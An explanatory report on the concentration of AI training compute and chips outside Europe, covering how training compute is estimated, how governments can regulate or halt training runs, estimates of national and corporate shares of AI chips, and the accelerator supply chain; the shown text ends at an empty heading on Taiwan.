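# The concentration of AI training compute and chips outside Europe

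## What AI training needs and how governments get a hold on it

Companies train advanced AI models in large data centres full of specialised chips. Most of those chips are in the United States or belong to American companies, while Europe has roughly a twentieth of the world's AI computing capacity, known as *compute*. Leading models need so much compute that governments now treat it as a way to promote, restrict or supervise AI. The European Union has rules for models that companies train mostly outside its borders, the United States decides who may buy American chips, and China is trying to do without them. How far these efforts can succeed depends on what a training run physically needs and who can stop one.

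### What happens in a training run

Nearly all leading models are neural networks, which use very large sets of adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*, to turn an input into an output. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training begins with parameters that are close to random. The computer passes a batch of text through the network (the forward pass), measures how far the predictions were from the real text, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts every parameter slightly. A training run repeats this loop across trillions of *tokens*, the words and word fragments into which developers split text.

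Training an AI model takes a very large number of simple arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication). For each token, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and a backward pass about four, so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) applies this rule to a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model that Meta released in 2024, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, compared that figure with a more detailed calculation and found a difference of only about 6%.

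An ordinary processor can do many kinds of work but handles only a few calculations at a time. An AI accelerator is much less flexible but does thousands of multiplications and additions at once. Most accelerators are GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics that AI researchers adopted around 2010 to 2012. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that peak, one H100 would need about 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used 16,384 of them, enough to finish in under ten weeks at the same 40%.

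The chips used to train a model have to work as one machine. Each chip handles a share of the text or a slice of the network, and the chips must pool their results before the next step can begin. A slow connection leaves thousands of expensive chips idle, so developers put them close together, usually in one data centre and sometimes in a few sites joined by very fast links. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates training as the least portable kind of AI work, because it needs a place that can already supply the power, cooling and networking. Before a run starts, though, the developer can pick any such place in the world, because no customer is waiting for a response during training and users don't notice where a model was trained.

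### Running a model, and the experiments that come first

Running a finished model, or *inference*, needs only the forward pass. One token from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^11 operations, so Meta could have generated some 47 trillion tokens with the compute it used to train the model. Inference is also easy to split up. An operator can copy the weights to a hundred sites and have each serve nearby users, which is why Erben and colleagues expect the very largest clusters to be useful mainly for training. A popular model may well consume more resources serving all its users than it did in training, but no single site has to supply them all. Cruzes notes that inference often accounts for most of the total energy and water use.

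Researchers also use these chips for experiments. Before a large run, they test network designs, data mixtures and training methods in many smaller runs, and discard most of the resulting models. Little of this appears in the official figure for a model's training compute. The European Commission lets providers leave out exploratory research and failed experiments, reasoning that these improve the model only through the lessons people draw from them. It does count the compute used to generate private training text with another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

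The compute figure for a finished model leaves out the research behind it, so it understates what the developer needed, and outsiders rarely learn by how much. A company with only enough chips for one big run would struggle to know which run to do. A government that withholds chips from a foreign developer therefore slows its research as well as the final run.

### Measuring a run

Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate training compute without knowing anything about the model:

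training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Take 1,000 chips of the H100 class, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak for 30 days. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so:

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

That is a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

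Because the formula multiplies the number of chips by the training time, a developer with fewer chips can train for longer, and 500 chips would reach the same total in 60 days. But Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a leading run at two to four months and think it unlikely that one will ever last more than a year. A four-month run at 40% of peak performance needs about 2,400 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 24,000 to reach 10^26. A shortage of chips therefore delays a developer at first, and rules out the largest runs only if it becomes severe.

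The share of peak chip speed that a training run achieves is the hardest number for an outsider to know. Language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60%, because chips lose time moving data through memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. An observer who knows only that 1,000 H100s ran for 30 days can only narrow the total to between 5 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The number format adds to the uncertainty, since a chip can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts both the same way. Developers have these details for their own runs, and the Commission asks them for an estimate accurate to within 30%.

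Erben and colleagues prefer this hardware formula for regulators over the one based on parameters and tokens, because it doesn't require a developer to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset. The company that rented out the chips could also confirm at least part of the answer.

### Why chips make a better handle than data or algorithms

Much of the later debate about governing AI through its hardware starts from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which credits Tim Hwang with an early version of the idea in 2018. The paper, by 19 researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argues that compute, unlike the other ingredients of AI, is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a highly concentrated supply chain.

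Large AI training sites are hard to hide because of their size. One can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need both building permits and a major grid connection. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a site in Iowa, of the type that OpenAI used for GPT-4, which probably drew more than 100 megawatts. One estimate put the number of data centres in that class at only about 140 worldwide in 2023. It may be possible to hide one underground or inside a factory, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer in such a place. A bigger problem is that satellite images of a data centre don't show what work is going on inside. To find out, a government needs the operator's records, and asking for them raises questions of privacy.

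Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object with limited capacity. A developer must own or rent a chip to use it, and whoever holds the chip can cut off other users. Nobody can be excluded from using data and algorithms once they are public, because anyone can copy them almost for free. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Trained models are also hard to control once a developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them. People can then run copies on modest hardware in places no regulator knows about, so control over the original training site no longer limits the model's use.

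The formula can be used to quantify compute, within its margins of error. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, but there is no comparable measure of a research team's talent. Chip production is also concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. A government that can influence either company has some control over chips before any data centre buys them.

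Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the argument. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, and some dangerous specialised models never needed much. A newer objection is that developers can now get more out of a model at inference, by letting it reason at length or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the main threshold rules don't cover this. In its illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. The hundredfold gap is hypothetical, but the direction seems right. Greater use of inference weakens rules based on training FLOP more than it weakens control over the chips themselves, since long reasoning needs accelerators too. However, those accelerators can be spread over many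 smaller sites, where detection is harder.

### Four places to get a hold

A government can use compute to control AI training only if it has power over some part of the training run. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) distinguish three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the accelerators. The developer's nationality is a fourth level, because the company that trains a model often rents its chips from another company.

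If a Canadian developer rents 1,000 Nvidia chips in a Swedish data centre from an American cloud company to train a model, three governments have some hold on the training run.

| Layer | Government | What it could try to do |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | Sweden | Refuse permits or power, inspect the site, seize equipment |
| Nationality of the operator | United States | Order the company to keep records, report the customer or cut it off |
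| Nationality of the chip designer | United States | Refuse a licence for the sale of chips or replacements |
| Nationality of the developer | Canada | Order the developer to test, report, delay or withhold the model |

These governments have leverage at different times. The chip designer's government has the most before delivery. Once the chips are running in Sweden, its leverage is limited to spare parts, software support and the next order. The operator's government can act during the training run. The developer's government can still act afterwards, when the model exists and the chips are being used for other work.

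Which countries look "sovereign" depends heavily on the level at which sovereignty is measured. Hawkins and colleagues surveyed nine large public cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found AI accelerators in 33 countries, nine of which had only hardware suited to running models. If the operator must also be a domestic company, the list shrinks to the United States, China and a handful of European countries. The survey leaves out smaller local providers, which probably makes some countries look more dependent than they are, and it doesn't cover the data centres that companies such as Meta build for their own use. Hawkins and colleagues don't name one level as the right one. Attracting foreign-owned data centres, for instance, can make a country's supply of compute more secure, but those data centres use its electricity,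 water and land.

### From a legal claim to control

A state's authority to make and enforce rules is called *jurisdiction*, and international law recognises several grounds for claiming it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, explains the two most relevant here. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Sweden's claim over the data centre rests on this principle, and other states could argue that it lets them regulate conduct abroad that causes harm on their territory. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, so the United States can claim jurisdiction over the cloud company's work in Sweden. The paper calls such a connection a "jurisdictional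 hook" and suggests that the United States could use its authority over American operators to exert control over chips that have already left the country, when it is too late for export controls.

Some laws already apply to a company's activities abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* gives two examples. The US CLOUD Act requires American providers to disclose data under their control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad. But these laws cover information and cooperation, so a government that wanted to halt a customer's training run would need separate authority in its own law, even where international law let it claim jurisdiction.

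A valid claim also doesn't guarantee control. Several governments can have valid claims over the same data centre, and Richardson and colleagues write that actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. In the Swedish example, suppose that the US government orders the cloud company to cut off the Canadian developer and Sweden orders it to keep providing service. If the company's managers, most of its assets and the people with administrator access are in the United States, it will probably obey the US government. Swedish police could take over the building, but they would lack the staff, software and passwords needed to run the chips as a cluster. Cruzes similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and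 act on it.

The Swedish government would be in a stronger position if it instead wanted the training run to end and the US government wanted it to continue. Swedish officials could have the electricity cut off, and no US order would restore it. A government has a good chance of stopping a run on its territory, but much less power to keep one going when a foreign operator wants to leave.

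## Where AI chips are and who owns them

A government can most easily stop a training run on its own territory. About three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. China has between 5% and 15%, depending on what one counts, and Europe probably has 3% to 5%. These figures are all estimates because there is no public register of AI chips. Most come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. It keeps separate datasets on where chips are and who owns them, and the results differ because companies put chips in foreign countries and buy chips for others to use.

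### Counting by location

The older of two estimates by location comes from a database of *GPU clusters*, groups of AI chips that can work together on one job. Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2025, about three quarters of the world's cluster performance was in the United States and 15% was in China. Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had very small shares.

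Researchers add clusters to this database one at a time, from company announcements, news reports and government documents, so it covers clusters best when their owners disclose information about them. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is generally opaque. The figures are also getting old. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's compute capacity recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, the chips running in May 2025 would make up about a quarter of capacity eighteen months later.

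A newer estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so trade data can track most of the world's supply from there to the countries that import it. Chips that China makes for itself don't cross a border, so the researchers add those from production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. If the newest chips are going to the United States at a higher rate than older ones did, its share of the total is still rising.

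Customs records are the better guide to where chips are because they don't depend on anyone announcing a data centre. But they typically give a category of goods and a value, and analysts have to estimate the computing power from those. They also don't show whether a chip is in use, and a smuggler's paperwork will name the wrong destination.

### Counting by owner

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called *hyperscalers* because of the size of their data centres. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the leading hyperscalers.

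The 71% is close to the 72% in the customs estimate by coincidence. The ownership figure includes the five companies' chips abroad, such as those at Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, and excludes other owners' chips in the United States. Some of those other owners are also American, such as the cloud company CoreWeave and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, so American companies own more than 71% in total.

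To get these numbers, the researchers start from the total sales of five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). They divide the chips among buyers using financial reports, capital spending, analysts' estimates and their own study of large data centres. They express the result in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. By the end of 2025, companies worldwide had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents.

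These estimates have large margins of error. Epoch AI estimates that Google's stock of TPUs, the accelerators it designs itself, is equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, with a range from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. That range is wider than the Chinese companies' total estimated stock. With errors this large, a change of one or two percentage points in an owner's share means very little, but no plausible correction would take the five companies' combined share below half of the total.

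Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most leading developers don't own the chips they use to train and run their models. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of theirs, so they hardly appear in the ownership data.

### Five figures for China

Because the estimates count different things, China's share can be anything from 5% to 18%.

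| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Computing power of chips acquired since 2022, by location | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Number of chips, by location | October 2026 | – | about 18% |
| Computing power of chips, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% |
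| Electrical power of chips, by owner | Early 2026 | – | about 11% |

The estimates differ partly because of what each method leaves out. The 5% for Chinese owners excludes smuggled chips, which on Epoch AI's middle estimate came to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world total. Adding them would close more than half of the gap with the customs estimate of 10%. Neither the 5% nor the two estimates by location include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, so all three probably understate what Chinese developers can use.

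The estimates also come from different dates. China's share of ownership has been falling, and the 15% figure is the oldest in the table. It's hard to say how much of the drop from 15% to 10% is real, because the method changed between the two estimates.

The rest of the spread comes from the units. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, uses the ownership data to give China's share of the world's AI compute in two units. The share is about 11.5% in gigawatts, the electrical power that the hardware can draw, but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do fewer calculations with the same electricity. If both percentages are right, Chinese-owned AI hardware does only about 40% as much calculation per watt as hardware owned elsewhere.

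China's share looks even larger when measured by number of chips, because a count treats weak and strong chips as equal. China has 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to China's reliance on less capable chip models and to export controls.

Gigawatts are the natural unit for planning a power grid, and they work for comparing Europe with the United States, which use the same hardware. H100-equivalents are much better for comparisons with China, but the conversion uses only each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. It ignores the chip's memory and its connections to other chips, which matter a lot in practice. Epoch AI found that in the year when rated compute grew 2.6 times, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, so the rated figure missed much of the improvement.

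### Is Europe's share really 5%?

Europe 2031 assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of global AI compute, down from the 6% to 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Its figure for Europe includes Norway and the United Kingdom, so the European Union's share must be lower.

The forecast's other numbers make it possible to check the 5%. It puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, with current growth of around 2.2 times a year. From a database of known and announced European sites of at least 10 megawatts (MW), it expects Europe to have about 2 GW by the end of 2026. That gives:

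world capacity at the end of 2026 = 30 GW × 2.2 = 66 GW

Europe's share = 2 GW ÷ 66 GW ≈ 3%

Europe would need 3.3 GW to have 5% of 66 GW. The two claims are compatible only if the 5% refers to the start of the year. Europe would then have begun 2026 with 1.5 GW and increased that by a third during the year, while world capacity more than doubled. On those numbers, the European share would have dropped below 5% by the summer.

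The database may be missing some sites. Europe 2031 acknowledges that no complete public list exists and that ordinary cloud data centres outside its database may hold some AI chips. These would have to add about 1.3 GW, two thirds of the recorded 2 GW, to bring Europe's share back to 5%, and Europe 2031 expects their contribution to be small. Some of the recorded 2 GW may also not be ready on time, which would lower the share. The evidence fits a share of 3% to 5%, and the lower half of that range looks more likely by the end of 2026.

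In the default forecast, which assumes that European policy stays as ambitious as it is now, Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028 and falls back to slightly above 5% in 2031. Europe would then have almost 21 GW out of about 370 GW worldwide, with 37% of the European capacity in France and 9% each in Norway and Germany. The United States would have slightly less than 70% of the world total, China about 15% and all other countries about 11%.

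The forecast of 8% for Europe seems optimistic. Even if the rest of the world stopped building at the end of 2026, Europe would need 5.3 GW (8% of 66 GW), more than two and a half times what it is due to have by then. Because the rest of the world will keep building, Europe's capacity would have to grow several times over within about two years. The forecast assumes that developers will complete most of the projects they have announced.

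### Planned data centres

Adding announced projects to a country's existing capacity causes much bigger errors. Rankings that do this can put the United Arab Emirates (UAE) second in the world.

Epoch AI's cluster database marks each entry as existing or planned, and adding the two together overstates how much computing power countries have. The UAE ranks second to the United States in such a total because the database lists a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100-equivalents and a planned 1 GW phase of Stargate UAE, a project for OpenAI, at 2.5 million. Together these come to 22.5 million, more than all the AI chips that companies worldwide had bought by the end of 2025. Saudi Arabia's largest planned sites add up to about 7 million and South Korea's to 5 million. The American total is also inflated, as it includes a rumoured 20-million campus for Meta that the database labels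 as unlikely.

The Emirati figure also counts some capacity twice, because it adds the Stargate phase to the 5 GW campus that already includes it. The 20 million is a very rough conversion from electrical power and assumes the much more efficient chips that may be available in 2030. That is 4,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the largest American site currently has about 1,200. At the American site's rate, 5 GW would amount to only 6 million H100-equivalents.

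In mid-2026 Stargate UAE had no chips running. Epoch AI projected that it would start in December 2026 with about 250,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 1% of the UAE's total in the ranking, and reach 2 million in 2028. The UAE may well become important for AI training, but until those chips arrive, its government has no training runs at these sites to inspect or switch off, and the American government still has a say in whether the chips are delivered.

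### The largest sites

Training needs many chips in one place, so the size of the biggest sites matters as well as the national total. The United States is even further ahead in the size of its biggest sites than in its national total.

| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, US | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 (November 2026) |
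| New Carlisle, Indiana, US | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 (November 2026) |
| Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | Alibaba | 130,000 (January 2026) |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | 32,000 (April 2026) |

These figures come from Epoch AI, whose researchers study satellite images, building permits and company documents. Where they don't know the number of chips, they may estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible on its roof or beside it. About 80% of their power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so they can't reliably rank sites of similar size. In early November 2026, New Carlisle was in first place with 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 had 946 MW. By the end of the month, the estimate for Colossus 2 had risen to 1,246 MW.

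The size of Colossus 2's lead also depends on whether sites are compared by electrical power or computing power. It has 20% more electrical power than Amazon's New Carlisle site but 80% more computing power, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt than the newest Nvidia hardware. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has less electrical power than New Carlisle but more computing power, at just over a million H100-equivalents.

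Sines was the only European site in the mid-2026 data, and Colossus 2 has about 46 times its computing power. Sines may not be Europe's largest site, because the researchers concentrate on sites that will eventually draw about 100 MW or more, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and don't claim to find them all. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, estimated that the sites they followed held roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute in July 2026. Even so, a European site close to the size of New Carlisle would be very hard to miss. The two largest American sites together have about 2.3 GW, more than the 2 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts for all of Europe at the end of 2026.

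A site that is small by these standards can still train a powerful model. If all the chips at Sines were used for a single training run at 40% of their peak speed, they would reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about nine days. Developers can therefore train models of that size in Europe despite its low share of chips, but the low share is a barrier for those who want to keep up with the largest American runs.

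Much larger sites are planned in Europe. Sines should grow to about 470,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027. The largest planned European site in the 2025 cluster database is a 1 GW campus in France, which the French developer Mistral is expected to use. The database lists it at 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2028, slightly fewer than Colossus 2 already has. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Some of these planned projects will be late.

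It can be hard to tell who controls chips from where they are. The chips at the Portuguese site belong to Nscale, a British company, which provides them to Microsoft. A table of national shares counts them as European, but the American customer may matter more to a government that wants to know who decides what runs on them.

### Who uses the chips, and how much goes to training

The leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them owned or rented at the end of 2025, and warns that these numbers are more tentative than Epoch AI's usual data.

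Among the leading AI laboratories, OpenAI has the most reliable estimate of chips used. It disclosed 1.9 GW of data centre capacity, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s given the chips it was probably using. A separate calculation from its reported $16 billion of spending on cloud computing gives a similar answer. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a million H100s or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are little better than guesses, because their parent companies also use chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and Google rents many to customers. If each laboratory gets about half of its parent's chips, the two together use roughly 15% of the world total.

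These percentages depend on how many of the chips sold are running. Companies had bought 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them. If they take six months, 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14%. The rest of the world's compute goes to smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and other kinds of AI such as image generation, biology and recommendation systems.

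OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. In the spring of 2026, outside forecasters projected that each would have 5 to 6 GW of AI computing capacity by the end of the year. If the forecasters are right, each company will have more than twice as much as Europe.

How much of this goes to training is much less clear. The five estimates combine research, training and inference, as does the newer dataset described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). But a four-month training run of 10^26 FLOP would have used about 24,000 H100s, or only 1.4% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025. A run ten times as large would have used 14%. Unless OpenAI's final training runs were far larger than that, most of its chips must have been used for other work, such as running experiments and answering users.

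A country's share of training therefore depends both on its share of the world's chips and on whether any single site is large enough. Sines already has enough chips for the 10^26 run, if Microsoft used the whole site for it. The run ten times as large would need about 240,000 H100s, which Sines won't have before its planned expansion in 2027.

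## The supply chain behind one AI accelerator

The American lead in AI chips depends on factories that are mostly outside the United States. Nvidia designs its B300 accelerator in California, but a Taiwanese company makes it with Dutch machines and fits it with memory that comes mainly from South Korea. Some of these steps have only one capable supplier, so a few governments have power over the supply of AI chips long before they reach a data centre.

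### From design to server

Most of the market shares in the table come from the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanied its proposal for a second EU Chips Act. The last column is a rough estimate of how long customers would need to get the same output elsewhere if the leading supplier disappeared.

| Step | Leading firms | Share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
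| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (US) | US firms: 96% of AI chips sold in the EU (2024) | 2–3 years |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | About 80% (2025) | 5 years or more |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10 years or more |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 67% of all contract chipmaking (late 2024) | 5 years or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly 100% | 2–3 years |
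| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most | 1–2 years |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan) | Most | Under a year |

Nvidia's engineers write code that describes what a chip should do. Design software turns the code into a layout of billions of transistors and checks that the chip will work and that a factory can make it. The programs work as a suite, which makes it hard to replace just one, and open-source alternatives don't cover the whole process for advanced chips. Siemens EDA belongs to a German company, but most of the technology it sells came from Siemens's purchase of the American firm Mentor Graphics, so US export rules may apply to it. In May 2025 the US government briefly required licences to sell design software to Chinese customers. The European Commission warns that a similar restriction on Europe would severely limit its ability to design advanced chips.

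The factory then prints the layout onto silicon, one layer at a time, by shining light through or off a patterned plate called a mask. Finer patterns need light with a shorter wavelength, and the finest need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. In ASML's machines, a laser from the German company Trumpf hits tens of thousands of drops of molten tin every second, and the hot tin gives off EUV light. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Another German company, Zeiss, makes the mirrors, and ASML's American subsidiary Cymer develops the light source in San Diego.

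ASML worked on EUV for about twenty years before chipmakers began mass production with it around 2019, and no competitor is close to matching it. Chinese firms are still learning to make the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Science Talk's *Europe's AI Value Chain Position* (2026) reports that a consortium involving Huawei planned to deliver five DUV machines in 2026. A headline in Bits&Chips' *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* mentions a Chinese start-up's prototype EUV source with an output of 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use several hundred watts.

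TSMC makes the B300's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Finishing a wafer takes several months of repeated printing, etching and depositing material. A new factory for the most advanced chips costs $20 billion to $30 billion, but competitors lag in large part because they lack the know-how that TSMC's staff have built up over decades. Even TSMC, which began building its first Arizona factory in 2021, didn't start volume production there until around the end of 2024. Intel has struggled to win outside customers for its factories despite long experience of making its own chips.

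Europe has no factory that makes leading-edge chips for outside customers. The closest is Intel's plant at Leixlip in Ireland, which makes Intel's own chips with a process one generation behind the best. TechInsights' *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) describes the Commission's plan for a €30 billion AI chip factory. If construction started in 2027 and went as fast as TSMC's project in Arizona, the factory would start volume production in 2030 or 2031.

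An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the logic dies from sitting idle. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200. Micron is the only American supplier, but the United States had less than 3% of the world's manufacturing capacity for all types of memory chips in 2023, compared with 42% for South Korea. The US government's power over Micron therefore comes more from the company's nationality than from the location of its factories.

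TSMC then places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of densely wired silicon, a process it calls CoWoS. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections. Finally, companies such as Foxconn build the packaged chips into servers in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States, often with 72 accelerators in one liquid-cooled cabinet. Server assembly is the easiest step to move because several firms can do it and it needs no unique machines.

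Some less famous products are just as hard to replace. Two Japanese companies, AGC and Hoya, supply about 93% of the blank plates for EUV masks. Another Japanese firm, Ajinomoto, makes about 95% of an insulating film used in the base of large processors. Even where another supplier exists, a factory may need weeks or months to test its gas or chemical before switching. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share of equipment and materials for American chipmakers at just over 5%, but China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) concludes that even the United States can't realistically become self-sufficient in chips.

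### Which part is scarcest

Memory is probably the main limit on AI accelerator production at the moment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of three components went to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in 2024 and 2025.

Packaging ran short first. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and the four companies' share fell to between 80% and 85%.

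HBM became scarce during 2025, and by the second half of the year the same four companies were using nearly all of it. Chinese companies had been major buyers, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024. New US export controls then closed that market, but fast-growing American demand soon absorbed the freed supply. The three manufacturers have now sold almost everything they can make, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines they need. The European Commission's assessment, using figures from February 2026, puts HBM supply at 56% to 66% of demand.

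The shortage also shows up in costs. The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory now makes up roughly two thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, up from half at the start of 2024.

Logic looks much less scarce in these data. The four companies used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, because phones, computers and networking equipment need them too. An AI company that wants more wafers can outbid a phone maker for them instead of waiting for a new factory.

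Some industry executives nevertheless blame the shortage on TSMC's factories. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that the bottleneck is "TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption", but he was comparing wafers with electricity and didn't mention memory. An executive at Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips, said that TSMC was reaching its production limits, which could mean packaging as well as wafers, since TSMC does both. These remarks are more recent than Epoch AI's data, which end in 2025. The supply of logic dies may well have tightened since then, because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a newer process for which demand is growing. But a chipmaker that got more wafers today would still need more memory to go with them.

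The shortage will ease slowly in either case. Chipmakers need years to build a factory, and they are wary of expanding because past booms left them with excess capacity.

### From lithography machines to gigawatts

The number of EUV machines limits how many AI chips the world can make. Europe 2031 uses this limit to check its forecast that the world will have about 370 GW of AI computing capacity in 2031. It assumes there will be around 700 machines by then, based on an estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel. In theory, the machines could produce chips for 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031.

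The output of one machine depends on how quickly the total reaches 700. Suppose, for illustration, that it rises steadily from 300 at the start of 2026 to 700 at the end of 2031, an average of 500 over six years:

500 machines × 6 years = 3,000 machine-years

780 to 870 GW ÷ 3,000 machine-years = 0.26 to 0.29 GW per machine per year

One gigawatt of AI chips would then need three and a half to four machines working for a full year.

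Not all of that output will go to AI, because the same machines make chips for phones and computers. If AI gets half, the limit falls to between 390 and 430 GW, still above the forecast of 370 GW. About 30 GW of the 370 GW already existed at the start of 2026. Producing the other 340 GW would take about 40% to 44% of the machines' total output, and somewhat more if data centres also have to replace old chips.

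Europe 2031 expects growth in AI compute to slow from 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because of limits on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. By its own figures, the machines are a tight limit only if AI can't get much more than half of their output. Half would be far more than the 11% of advanced logic wafers that the four American designers used in 2024 and 2025, although the two percentages aren't directly comparable because memory makers also use EUV. The forecast still requires AI companies to take capacity from other buyers. Until at least 2027, memory and packaging are likely to limit production more than lithography does.

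### Exposure to a crisis over Taiwan

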